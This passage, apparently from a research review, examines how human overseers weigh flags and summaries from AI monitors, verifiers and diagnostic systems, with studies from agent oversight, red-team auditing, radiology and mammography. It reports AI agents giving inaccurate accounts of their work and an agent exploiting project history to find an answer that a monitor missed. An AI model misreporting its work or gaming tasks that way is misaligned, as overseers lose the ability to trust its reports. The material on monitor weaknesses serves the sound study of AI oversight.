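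These figures are probably better than a developer would get in practice. Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold using the same harmless transcripts on which they measured false alarms. Gemma 4 was the monitor, but it also wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tools. The researchers repeated some tests with other models, partly to check whether this overlap affected the results. They also warn that good results on the benchmark are not evidence that the monitor would catch an attacker who is trying to evade it.

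### When second-hand evidence looks original

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) comes close to testing whether an AI verifier at a later stage notices that it has received a summary in place of the original record. In the computer networks it studies, agents change the settings of several routers. The system then collects output from the routers into a dossier, and an AI verifier judges whether the dossier shows that the change worked.

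One experiment tested two verifiers, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, on six sound dossiers and four altered versions of each. Every altered version had one visible defect: an outdated snapshot, output from the wrong command, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw router output. Both verifiers assessed every dossier three times and accepted all six sound ones and all 24 altered ones each time.

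Approvals from verifiers that accept everything are no evidence, though an overseer who heard that two models had each approved a dossier three times might find them convincing. If the 24 cases were independent, a verifier that rejects up to 12% of such dossiers could still plausibly have accepted them all. The cases came from only six network tasks, so the true rejection rate could be higher, and stronger models might also do better.

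A simple program with rules for the four defects rejected all 24 altered dossiers and accepted the six sound ones. The researchers wrote it with those defects in mind, so it would not detect a fifth kind. In a related experiment, 27 dossiers contained records that came from the wrong router, had been swapped for others, or were out of date. A baseline that checked only the visible content accepted all 27, while the system's fixed checks, which track where and when each record originated, rejected them all.

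The verifiers may have failed because their instructions didn't mention these particular defects. Zhong and colleagues saw this with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. When they showed it an agent that had found the correct solution by searching the project's history instead of working it out, the model labeled this a routine step. It identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit. This was a single case, but it suggests that a monitor's hit rate can depend heavily on whether its instructions mention the type of harm that occurs.

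### Why counts of verdicts should not be added

A dashboard might show an overseer how many runs each of several methods flagged. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, compared four such methods on the same 456 runs, in which an AI agent handled support cases for a telephone company with simulated customers:

- The outcome score checks whether the run ended as the benchmark requires. It failed 231 runs.
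- The rule checker looks for violations of 19 rules, such as a ban on restoring a phone line after its contract has ended. It flagged 338 runs.
- The support check asks whether the agent's own readings justified certain claims and purchases. It flagged 117 runs. In one of them, the agent told a customer that plenty of data remained and then sold the customer more.
- The monitor is a simple statistical classifier that Huang trained on the outcome scores, so that it could warn of failures before the end of a run. It flagged 183 runs.

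None of these methods uses a language model as a judge, but language-model verdicts would raise the same problem. The four counts add up to 869, nearly twice the number of runs, but the methods flagged only 407 different runs. The next table shows how often each pair of methods flagged the same run, and how often they would have done so by chance given their totals.

| Pair | Flagged by both | Expected by chance |
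|---|---|---|
| Monitor and outcome score | 161 | 93 |
| Rule checker and outcome score | 178 | 171 |
| Rule checker and support check | 102 | 87 |
| Rule checker and monitor | 131 | 136 |
| Support check and outcome score | 46 | 59 |
| Support check and monitor | 30 | 47 |

The monitor and the outcome score agree far more often than chance because the monitor learned from the outcome scores. Once an overseer knows that a run failed, the monitor's alarm is not independent evidence of the failure. The monitor also misses violations that the outcome score misses. The agent wrongly restored a line in 30 runs. The benchmark passed 22 of them, and the monitor detected none of the 30 violations. After Huang retrained the monitor on the rule that these runs broke, it caught 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false.

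Two methods can overlap heavily because both are accurate, even if their errors are independent. Two monitors with the error rates of the running example would each flag 585 of 10,000 logs. If their flags were unrelated, they would have about 34 in common. If only their errors were independent, they would have about 106 in common, because both detect most of the harmful logs. Distinguishing shared accuracy from shared errors requires knowing which logs were harmful or, as with Huang's monitor, how the method was built.

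Overlap close to chance can be misleading too. The rule checker and the outcome score agree about as often as unrelated methods would, but they aren't independent evidence of the same fault. The rule checker flagged 77% of the runs that failed and 71% of those that passed, so its flag is almost useless for predicting the outcome. Runs flagged by the support check even failed less often than other runs. Most of these flags concern an agent that claimed to have fixed a fault without checking, and agents that get far enough to make that claim probably succeed more often. A run with both flags may therefore have two different problems, so it would be a mistake to multiply the likelihood ratios as if both methods had detected the same one.

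The totals also depend on what each method includes. Huang left out a formatting rule that the agent broke in 452 of the 456 runs. Including it would have raised the rule checker's count from 338 to at least 452 without revealing any new harm.

If the four methods had flagged runs independently at these rates, about 26 runs would have had no flags, but 49 had none. Huang does not count those 49 as fault-free, because each method checks for only one kind of problem, and all four would miss a fault of any other kind.

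## Studies of people who judge with AI reports in hand

In most studies of people who work with AI reports, the person can also see some of the original evidence, such as an agent's log, a conversation or an X-ray. Their task should be easier than that of the overseer in the running example, who sees only a summary. Even so, people in one experiment missed nearly half of an agent's wrong answers, and radiologists in another gave far too little weight to an AI system that was more accurate than most of them.

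### Checking an agent's answers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent whose log listed a side dish that wasn't in the cart. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once while the agent showed its usual mix of steps and summaries. Together, the participant and the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and a list of tuna appetizers from a recipe site wrong in five of ten. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. An omission like this is hard to find in a log, which lists only what the agent did.

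Participants got the aquarium task wrong ten times out of twelve, and it shows how a small error can change the result. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and used an estimate. Only three of the six noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said this "kinda defeats the point", but still trusted the answer.

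In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's answers on finished tasks were correct. The study tested three kinds of summary, which the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary was a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could always open the full record.

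| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan still looks sensible when the agent carries out one step badly, so a display that focuses on the plan can give people a reason to trust the result. This may be why the flowchart did worst. But each kind of summary was tested on its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

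The specification confused some participants because it was separated from the order of events. They went back to the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. On average, participants rated the full record as the best display for checking an answer, but also as the one they least liked to use.

In the third, better-controlled study, twelve new participants each judged eight answers from the agent, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. They had the usual full record for every answer. For four of the answers, they also had a checklist of requirements and assumptions, which linked each item to the relevant text or screenshot and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted.

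Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published are enough to work out the counts behind these percentages. (Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7.)

| | Full record | Full record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
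| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The checklist helped people catch errors faster, but they didn't catch more errors. Accuracy rose only because people with the checklist accepted two right answers that people with the plain record rejected.

The checklist also made people's confidence less informative. With the plain record, people were more confident when they accepted a right answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so a hesitant approval was a warning sign. With the checklist, they were about equally confident in both cases. If the next person in a chain received only "approved, fairly confident", they would have lost a useful clue. (There were only 11 missed errors with each display, and the confidence interval for the rise in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero.)

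A likely cause is that the researchers based the checklists on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green check mark beside that requirement. The checklist was therefore a report on a report, even though it appeared next to the original record.

Approval by these participants was weak evidence that an answer was right. With the plain record, they accepted 46% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones, so an approval only halved the odds that the answer was wrong. Many judged the answers by redoing the task in a browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday use. Because everyone had the full record, the study can't show how much worse people would do with only a summary.

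### What auditors did with flags and drafts

Park and colleagues gave 71 auditors an AI system's flag before the auditors recorded their own verdicts. The auditors were students on one university course, and most had never tried to provoke an AI system into failing. They attacked a shopping chatbot for twelve minutes without help and for twelve minutes with AI agents that suggested attacks, flagged failures and drafted reports.

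The flagging agent, called the Detector, flagged 275 of the 310 attempts that auditors made with AI help. Auditors recorded the same type of failure as the Detector on 264 of those 275 attempts, and the same severity on 222. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One auditor said that, with AI help, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

The auditors did not always agree with the Detector, even though these figures look like simple deference. They counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful attacks, so at least 224 of the attempts it flagged failed. If we take the auditors' verdicts as the truth, the Detector flagged at least 86% of the failed attempts, so its flags had a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2. Some auditors complained that it flagged harmless conversations.

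The auditors were less critical of the labels than of the basic claim. They rated 133 of the assisted attempts high or critical in severity, including at least 82 that they didn't count as successes. Some may have used the scale to describe the harm they were testing for, since the same mismatch appears without AI help, with 35 high or critical ratings and only 11 successes. But the share of high or critical ratings was 43% with AI help and 14% without it. The Detector's rating stayed in place unless the auditor changed it.

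The four practitioners at the end of the chain saw those labels in the combined dashboard, and each started in a different place. One looked at severity first, and so would have relied on a label that usually matched the Detector's. Another started with the category that had the most failures. A third put privacy, fairness and policy problems first, however rare they were, and the fourth wanted to know who had taken part in the audit and what the "safety" category covered.

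The practitioners could open the conversation behind any finding, and the dashboard showed both verdicts when the auditor and Detector disagreed. This is better than a bare summary, but the conversations help only if practitioners open them, and the paired verdicts appear only if the auditor recorded a disagreement. One practitioner objected that there were "a lot of rows to click into". When the auditor's label matched the Detector's, as it nearly always did, a practitioner couldn't tell whether the two had agreed independently or one had copied the other.

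AI help raised the auditors' average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%. Part of this increase may come from how auditors judged their attacks rather than from better attacks, because they decided for themselves what counted as a success, often after the Detector had flagged a failure. Independent experts who didn't know which attempts had AI help could have settled this, but the study had none.

### How radiologists weigh an AI prediction

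*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI reports changed the beliefs of 227 professional radiologists, which neither of those studies did. The radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Sometimes they also saw the patient's history, an AI system's predictions, or both. The AI system was an image classifier from 2019 that gave a probability for each abnormality. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists.

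The radiologists had plenty of information about the AI system. Before starting, they saw its accuracy on various conditions, a comparison with other radiologists, and fifty X-rays with its predictions. They then had to pass a comprehension test.

The AI system alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI system's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

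On average, the gains and losses from the AI predictions cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI system was confident that an abnormality was absent, and did harm when it gave an intermediate probability. Extra information can't make people worse off on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have combined the predictions with their own readings incorrectly.

To find those errors, Agarwal and colleagues analyzed readings by the 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays both with and without the AI system. They fitted a version of Grether's equation from the urn experiments, with one weight, b, on the AI prediction and another, d, on the radiologist's own reading. Both weights are 1 for a person who combines the two correctly. In the version that fitted best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave their own reading most of its proper weight and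 the AI prediction only about a quarter. In two other versions, which fitted significantly worse, b was also well below 1, at 0.25 and 0.53.

An overseer who used weights like these would react too weakly to a flag. Suppose the overseer has read the log in the running example and puts the chance of harm at 1%. A flag from an independent monitor, which has a likelihood ratio of 18, should raise that estimate to 15.4%. With the radiologists' weights, the estimate would rise only to 3.6%.

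The second error is treating the AI system's prediction as separate evidence. The radiologist and the AI system look at the same X-ray, so the prediction partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen. The best-fitting model was the one in which radiologists ignored this overlap.

Ignoring an overlap can exaggerate the evidence, and it can even push a person's belief in the wrong direction. For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. An AI system gives a middling score only to patients with a shadow. Among those patients, it gives that score to 20% of the ill and 60% of the healthy.

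Taken alone, a middling score is weak evidence of illness. Ill patients get one 18% of the time and healthy patients 12%, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. But a radiologist who has seen the shadow already puts the chance of illness at 33%. Among patients with a shadow, a middling score is three times as common in the healthy as in the ill, so it should lower the estimate to 14%. A radiologist who treats the score as separate evidence raises the estimate to 43% instead. If the radiologist gives the score a weight of only 0.26, the error is smaller, but the estimate still rises, to 36%.

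This happened often in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how the adjustment that ignores the overlap compared with the correct one.

| Adjustment that ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than the correct adjustment | 25% | Down 9.5 points |
| Right direction, but too large | 52% | Up 3.2 points |
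| Wrong direction | 22.5% | Up 4.2 points |

When each change is weighted by its share of the readings, the changes almost exactly cancel, which is why the average is flat. The experiment therefore supports what Fränken and colleagues found with fish and what Schum and Martin found with witnesses, this time with trained professionals doing something close to their normal work.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it would usually be better to give a case either to the AI system or to an unaided radiologist than to have a radiologist read it with the AI prediction. This conclusion depends on the errors they measured. If radiologists correctly combined the AI prediction with their own judgment, or if a fixed rule did it for them, using both would be more accurate than using either alone.

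The result is an average over radiologists who differed a good deal, and 48% of them did improve with the predictions. The radiologists had also made their own readings. An overseer who sees only the last summary hasn't read the log, so they can't double-count evidence from their own reading, but they could double-count evidence when two monitors report on the same log.

### Breast-cancer screening

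Breast cancer screening resembles monitoring in that nearly all cases are harmless and several verdicts follow one another. Screening programmes typically find cancer in five to eight women per thousand. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes screening in Germany, where two radiologists read each set of images independently and a consensus conference may then discuss the case.

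The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD added AI software as a third reader alongside two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists didn't know the software's result, and a high enough risk score from the software sent the images to a conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The conference decided which women to call back for more tests. The three readers therefore formed a panel, and the conference was a later stage.

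*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that the software alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists together, and that one radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists.

The conference treated some flags differently from others. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* covers 54,991 women, of whom 5,480 had their cases sent to the conference and 1,348 had to come back for tests. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

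| Who flagged the images | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI software | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI software and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI software and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The conference recalled women flagged by only one radiologist three times as often as women flagged by only the software, but the software's flags were twice as likely to lead to a detected cancer. The pattern was similar when two readers flagged the images. The conference recalled 57% of women flagged by both radiologists but not the software, and 39% of those flagged by one radiologist and the software, yet the second group had about seven times as many detected cancers per flagged woman. For invasive cancers only, Diagnostic Imaging's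 *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a smaller gap between single flags, with cancer found in 13% of women recalled on the software's flag and 3.07% of those recalled on one radiologist's flag.

One explanation is that the radiologists at the conference trusted a colleague's opinion more than the software's flag, and so demanded stronger evidence before acting on the flag. If so, they probably sent home some women who had cancer.

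But the conference could also have produced these figures by judging well. The software may flag many images that a radiologist can quickly recognize as harmless, along with a few clear cancers. The conference would then be right to dismiss most of the flags, and the few women it recalled would often have cancer. Deciding between the two explanations requires knowing how many of the dismissed women had cancer. The investigators planned to check this by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next.

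In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software read the images first and sent high-risk cases to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists could use its findings as they read. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this system or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI-supported system found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and cut the number of readings by 44%.

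Finding more cancers did not bring many more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Later results also look good but are less conclusive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI-supported group, a difference that could be due to chance.

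This result and that of the X-ray experiment, where professionals gained nothing on average from AI predictions, can both hold because the two studies measured different things. MASAI compared whole systems, and its software also selected which images got a second radiologist. This selection could improve results even if radiologists gave the software's findings too little weight.

The Korean study AI-STREAM is a more direct comparison because a single radiologist reads each case. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per thousand women with AI support and 5.01 without, with no significant change in recalls. So experts can benefit from an AI report, at least when the software is good and the report points to a place on the image they can re-examine.

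Large programmes outside randomized trials had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, AI-supported reading found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 without AI, with slightly fewer recalls. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per thousand, and the share of women with a false positive fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Without random assignment, differences between the women or the radiologists could explain some of these improvements.

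*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM into one estimate of how much AI helps. The estimate was a 13% gain, with an interval from a 17% loss to a 55% gain, but the paper advised against using it because the studies addressed different questions. None of the three studies compared second readers who knew the first verdict with second readers who didn't. We would learn the most about an overseer who receives a reviewer's opinion along with the original flag from that comparison.

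Radiologists and their managers can also learn how good screening software is, because further tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and interval cancers eventually reveal many of the misses. AI monitoring often lacks this kind of feedback.

### When people rely on AI too much or too little

Over-use means giving an AI verdict more influence than its accuracy justifies, and under-use means giving it less. People who accept nearly every verdict are therefore not over-using AI if nearly every verdict is right. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment under-used the predictions, and the people who checked Magentic-UI over-used its account of its own work. The auditors are harder to classify because nobody independently checked the Detector's flags, though their unedited reports suggest over-use.

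Unlike the radiologists, who had formed an opinion from the original evidence, someone checking an agent's answer often has no opinion until they redo the task. But having an opinion isn't enough to prevent over-use. Kovach and colleagues' participants estimated people's ages from photographs before seeing an AI verdict, and they still moved much too far when it contradicted a firm opinion. Radiologists have years of training, whereas people know they are bad at judging strangers' ages. Confidence in one's own skill may therefore matter more than forming an opinion first.

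Ignorance of the AI system's accuracy doesn't explain the pattern well. Liang found that people react too little to sources of unknown accuracy, but the radiologists under-used a source whose accuracy they knew. Kovach and colleagues told half their participants how accurate the AI model was, but this information made little difference.

The effort needed to disagree is probably another cause. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show mathematically that people can stop checking AI work without any bias at all. In their model, a worker hands a task to an AI system and chooses how much effort, s, to spend on checking the result. The worker's net gain from checking is

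$$(1-p_a)\,\big[(b+\ell)\,p_w-C_w\big]\,\phi(s)-C_v(s)$$

Here p_a is the chance that the AI system is right, φ(s) is the chance that the check finds an error if there is one, and C_v(s) is the cost of the check. A worker who finds an error redoes the task at cost C_w and succeeds with probability p_w. Succeeding rather than failing is worth b + ℓ to the worker.

The first factor, 1 − p_a, is the AI system's error rate. If it falls from 35% to 5%, the benefit of each check falls to a seventh of what it was, while the effort of checking stays the same. People may therefore check a better system so much less that more of its remaining errors get through. Huang and colleagues also show that the change can be sudden. Two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to find errors may behave quite differently, with one checking carefully and the other accepting everything. The employer may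 lose much more from a failure than the worker does, and so want more checking than the worker chooses to do.

This is a theory, not an experiment, but it fits the studies of agents and auditors. To be sure about an aquarium ticket, a participant had to repeat much of the agent's search. An auditor with twelve minutes to find as many failures as possible had little to gain from rewriting a draft. The radiologists could disagree with the AI system without extra effort because they had to read the X-ray anyway.

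We can't be sure that these are the causes, because no study here varied expertise, effort and prior opinion one at a time. None of them varied the number of AI stages between the person and the evidence either. If effort does matter, the same overseer could rely too much on clearances and too little on flags, because accepting a clearance takes no work, while acting on a flag means reading a long log or stopping somebody's job.

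In the running example, the monitor clears 9,415 logs, of which 10 are harmful, so an overseer would have to read about 940 cleared logs to find one harmful case, but only six or seven flagged logs. Never opening a cleared log may therefore be reasonable, but skipping the flagged logs makes sense only if the overseer believes that finding a harmful agent is worth less than the effort of reading seven logs.

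## Trials of aids for combining reports

People judge single pieces of evidence better than they combine them, so one aid is to let a machine combine them. In 1962, Ward Edwards proposed that people judge how strongly each item favoured one hypothesis over another, and that a computer use Bayes' rule to combine their judgements. The overseer in the running example would rate each report, and the computer would calculate the chance of harm.

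No published trial appears to have tested this kind of aid on a chain of AI monitors. The early trials used fictional wars and urn problems, and participants in the most recent one could see each case for themselves.

### Machine combination in an imaginary 1975

Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, describes a large simulation. Thirty-four students learned the history of an invented world and watched it for signs of five possible wars. They worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 items such as a satellite report that submarines had left Vladivostok.

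After each item, the students compared each war with continued peace. One group gave likelihood ratios, which the computer multiplied. The others combined the items in their heads and reported their current opinion as odds, a probability, or a fair price for insurance against that war. Edwards meant the insurance prices to represent how commanders worked at the time.

| What people gave after each item | People | Slope against machine combination | Odds of war when machine combination gives 99 to 1 |
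|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio (machine combines) | 8 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Current odds | 10 | 0.42 | 4.0 to 1 |
| Current probability | 6 | 0.39 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Insurance price | 10 | 0.27 | 1.9 to 1 |

The researchers had first tried to estimate the probability of each item under each hypothesis, but irrelevant detail made this unworkable. A report of a cake with candied edelweiss is less probable than a report of one with candied flowers, whether or not war is coming. A likelihood ratio avoids the problem because the detail lowers both probabilities by the same factor. The same applies to a monitor's explanation, whose exact wording is improbable whether or not the log is harmful.

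Edwards concluded that machine combination was at least twice as efficient as the next most efficient method. The scenarios had no correct answers, so "more efficient" means only that the final odds varied more from one scenario to another. When the machine-combined odds rose tenfold, the odds that people combined themselves rose by a factor of about 2.6. That is a slope of 0.42 on a logarithmic scale, which gives machine combination an advantage of 2.4 times (1/0.42). The same calculation gives 3.7 times for the insurance group, although Edwards reports four times in one place and five in another.

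Stronger answers are better only if the evidence justifies them. A smaller experiment by Lawrence Phillips, which Edwards includes, did have correct answers to compare against. Machine combination did far better than people's own odds and came roughly as close to the correct answers as one could hope, with errors in both directions. But in a 1963 study by Kaplan, Lichtenstein and Newman, machine combination did slightly worse than people when the task became complicated.

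Edwards designed this aid to correct conservatism, but Johnson's soldiers trusted a poor informant too much. The computer can't correct a rating that is too high, so an overseer who rated the reviewer's report of "harmful" by the soldiers' method would still put the chance of harm about two and a half times too high. Small errors also multiply, so an overseer who overrates ten items by 25% each ends up with odds 9.3 times too high.

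Dependence between items is a further difficulty. Edwards made the items as unrelated as possible and expected a smaller advantage with items that build on one another. When items are linked, the person has to rate each one in light of the earlier ones. In Edwards's example, a murder suspect is left-handed and the fatal blow came from the left, and together these facts are stronger evidence than either would suggest alone. An overseer would likewise have to remember to give no extra weight to a reviewer that read only the flag. Schum and Martin's students did not make this adjustment when they rated each witness as a whole.

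In a follow-up, six people could see the computer's running estimate while they rated each item, and five could not. On a logarithmic scale, the final odds varied 65% as much in the group that could see the estimate as in the group that could not. Edwards suspected that the people who could see it were partly adjusting their ratings until the display showed what they wanted. An overseer who watches a combined risk score might do the same, and the ratings would then no longer be judgements of the new report alone.

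### The Army's threat-diagnosis trial

Johnson and Halpin tested the idea on inferences with several steps. More than 20 intelligence officers took part in a pilot study and the main trial. Each read 50 messages about an enemy unit on manoeuvres near a border and judged whether it would attack, defend or withdraw. The computer used a simple version of their matrix model, which links the enemy's posture to these three actions through a set of indicators.

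Some officers judged only what each message implied about the enemy's posture and left the remaining steps to the computer. Others judged directly what it implied about the three actions. After each judgement, an officer saw either the computer's current estimate or just the next message.

Officers with the system gave a higher probability to the action that the enemy eventually took, and identified it earlier, than officers without it. They did better with the multistage model than with a single-stage one, and better when they could see the computer's estimates. Edwards found the opposite effect of seeing the estimates, and both samples were too small to show which result is right. Johnson and Halpin do not report the size of any of these differences.

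They also warn that the comparisons may be biased because they supplied the probabilities for the intermediate steps. Officers using the multistage model had the researchers' knowledge of how posture relates to action, while officers using the single-stage model had to judge that relationship unaided. The multistage model's advantage may have come from the supplied probabilities rather than from splitting up the inference. An overseer of AI monitors would need someone to supply equivalent probabilities.

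A single scenario is a weak test of how well people reason. Edwards illustrates this with poker chips. Someone draws five blue chips and one red from a bag that is mostly red. One person puts the chance that the bag is mostly red at 45% and another at 5%, when the evidence supports 3%. The first person gave the truth a higher probability but reasoned much worse.

All the officers thought the system could speed up operations and make their colleagues more willing to accept an analyst's conclusions. Most did not expect it to improve accuracy. If they were right, the aid would not give an overseer what they need, because it would make conclusions more persuasive without making them more accurate.

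### Does splitting an inference into steps help?

*On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* (Burns and Pearl, 1980) describes an earlier test by Gettys, Michel and Steiger (1973), who asked people to judge odds that depended on several steps and compared their answers with odds calculated from the same data. In the first experiment, which involved students' heights, test scores, sex and degree subjects, people did almost as well as the calculation. In the second, which used urns, the calculation did better. But the calculation used the actual frequencies, so the test did not show how well a machine would do if it had to work with people's estimates.

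Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, used only people's own estimates. About half of their 151 students answered questions directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The rest estimated the parts of each answer, which the researchers then combined. For the tobacco question, the parts included the population, the share of people who smoked and how much each smoker used.

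The split version was significantly more accurate in 9 of 13 comparisons and slightly less accurate in one. Splitting helped most on the questions people knew least about. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split answers. Splitting made little or no difference on the number of American families, which students could already estimate well. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two published studies and also found that splitting improved accuracy for nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not for six others.

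The share of logs that contain serious harm is extreme and uncertain, so splitting the estimate into parts might help an overseer estimate the base rate. The overseer could first estimate how many agents have access to something dangerous, and then how many of those would misuse it. The choice of parts may matter, since Armstrong and colleagues chose parts that people knew something about. Eleven students who had to devise their own parts did worse than eleven who were given parts, though the difference was not significant.

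Burns and Pearl tested a different kind of split. A hit rate is how often harm leads to a flag, so it runs from cause to effect, while the share of flags that are correct runs from effect to cause. Designers of decision aids usually asked for the cause-to-effect probabilities and calculated the others by Bayes' rule, because they assumed that people reason more easily from causes.

In a test of this, 107 undergraduates answered questions about themselves, and 58 graduate students estimated the proportions. For instance, some estimated how many students with blue-eyed mothers had blue eyes, and others estimated how many blue-eyed students had blue-eyed mothers. Each set of estimates could also be used to calculate the other.

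Only nine of 48 comparisons showed a significant difference, and two or three of those could be due to chance. Cause-to-effect estimates did better in six of the nine, and calculated estimates did better than direct ones in five. Burns and Pearl concluded that splitting a judgement can make it worse if the parts are less natural to think about than the whole.

An overseer who knows the work well might therefore estimate the share of correct flags directly, without first estimating hit rates and false-alarm rates. But this study covered everyday topics such as eye colour, and few people have comparable experience of misbehaving agents. A direct estimate also goes out of date when the base rate changes, whereas a likelihood ratio may not.

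### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule that requires no probabilities. A person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. This gives the same answer as a majority vote of all three, but the second person only has to judge the cases where the first two disagree.

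If each person is right with probability p, the AI system is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

$$pa+p^2(1-a)+(1-p)ap$$

When p and a are both 80%, this comes to 89.6%.

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The rule was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

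The cases where the person and the AI system disagreed explain the result. When the AI system was right in these cases, people who received its answer as advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while a second person who had not seen the advice reached the same answer 71% of the time. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study similarly gave AI predictions too little weight, which people cannot do under this rule.

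The rule does worse than advice when the AI system is wrong. People given advice rejected a wrong answer 80% of the time if they had first disagreed with it, but the tie-breaker did so only 47% of the time. That is slightly worse than a coin flip, because cases that mislead the AI system tend to mislead people too. Overall, the rule scored 10.4 points higher than advice when the AI system was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. If those figures stayed constant, the AI system would have to be right at least 53% of the time for the rule to match advice. In these datasets it was right 77% of the time.

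A bigger problem arises when people's accuracy is near chance. In one dataset, people told fake hotel reviews from real ones with only 51% accuracy, while the AI system was 87% accurate. The formula gives about 69% for the rule, so letting the AI system decide alone would be more accurate. When the AI system also explained its answers, the rule beat advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, and its three losses were all on these hotel reviews.

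The study has two other limits. It reanalysed old data, so no tie-breaker knew that a case was in dispute. The rule also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and that figure could be much higher in monitoring.

Suppose people apply the rule to the 585 flagged logs in the running example. Each person reads the log itself, has the same 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate as the monitor, and makes independent errors. The first person would disagree with the monitor on 479 logs, or 82%, because most flags are false alarms. After a second person broke those ties, 137 logs would count as harmful, 89 of them correctly. If the first person's judgment were final, 106 would count as harmful, 81 of them correctly. The second person's 479 readings therefore catch eight more harmful logs and add about 24 false alarms.

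It is also hard to keep people's judgments independent of the monitor's. If people receive only flagged logs, they know what the monitor concluded before they start reading. To hide this, somebody would have to mix in cleared logs, which means more logs to read.

### The numbers that every aid needs

*Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* (Fischer, Edwards and Kelly, 1978) sets out three assumptions behind the simplest method of combining reports by machine: each item is reliably observed and reported, the situation stays the same during the period of interest, and the items are independent given the truth. A chain of fallible monitors violates the first assumption unless somebody supplies each stage's error rates, and monitors that share a model may violate the third.

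A small mistake about dependence can matter more than a careful estimate of everything else. With the running example's monitor and an independent second monitor of the same quality, two flags justify a 76.6% chance of harm. Now suppose the second monitor copies the first on one log in ten and reads the rest independently. The likelihood ratio of two flags is then

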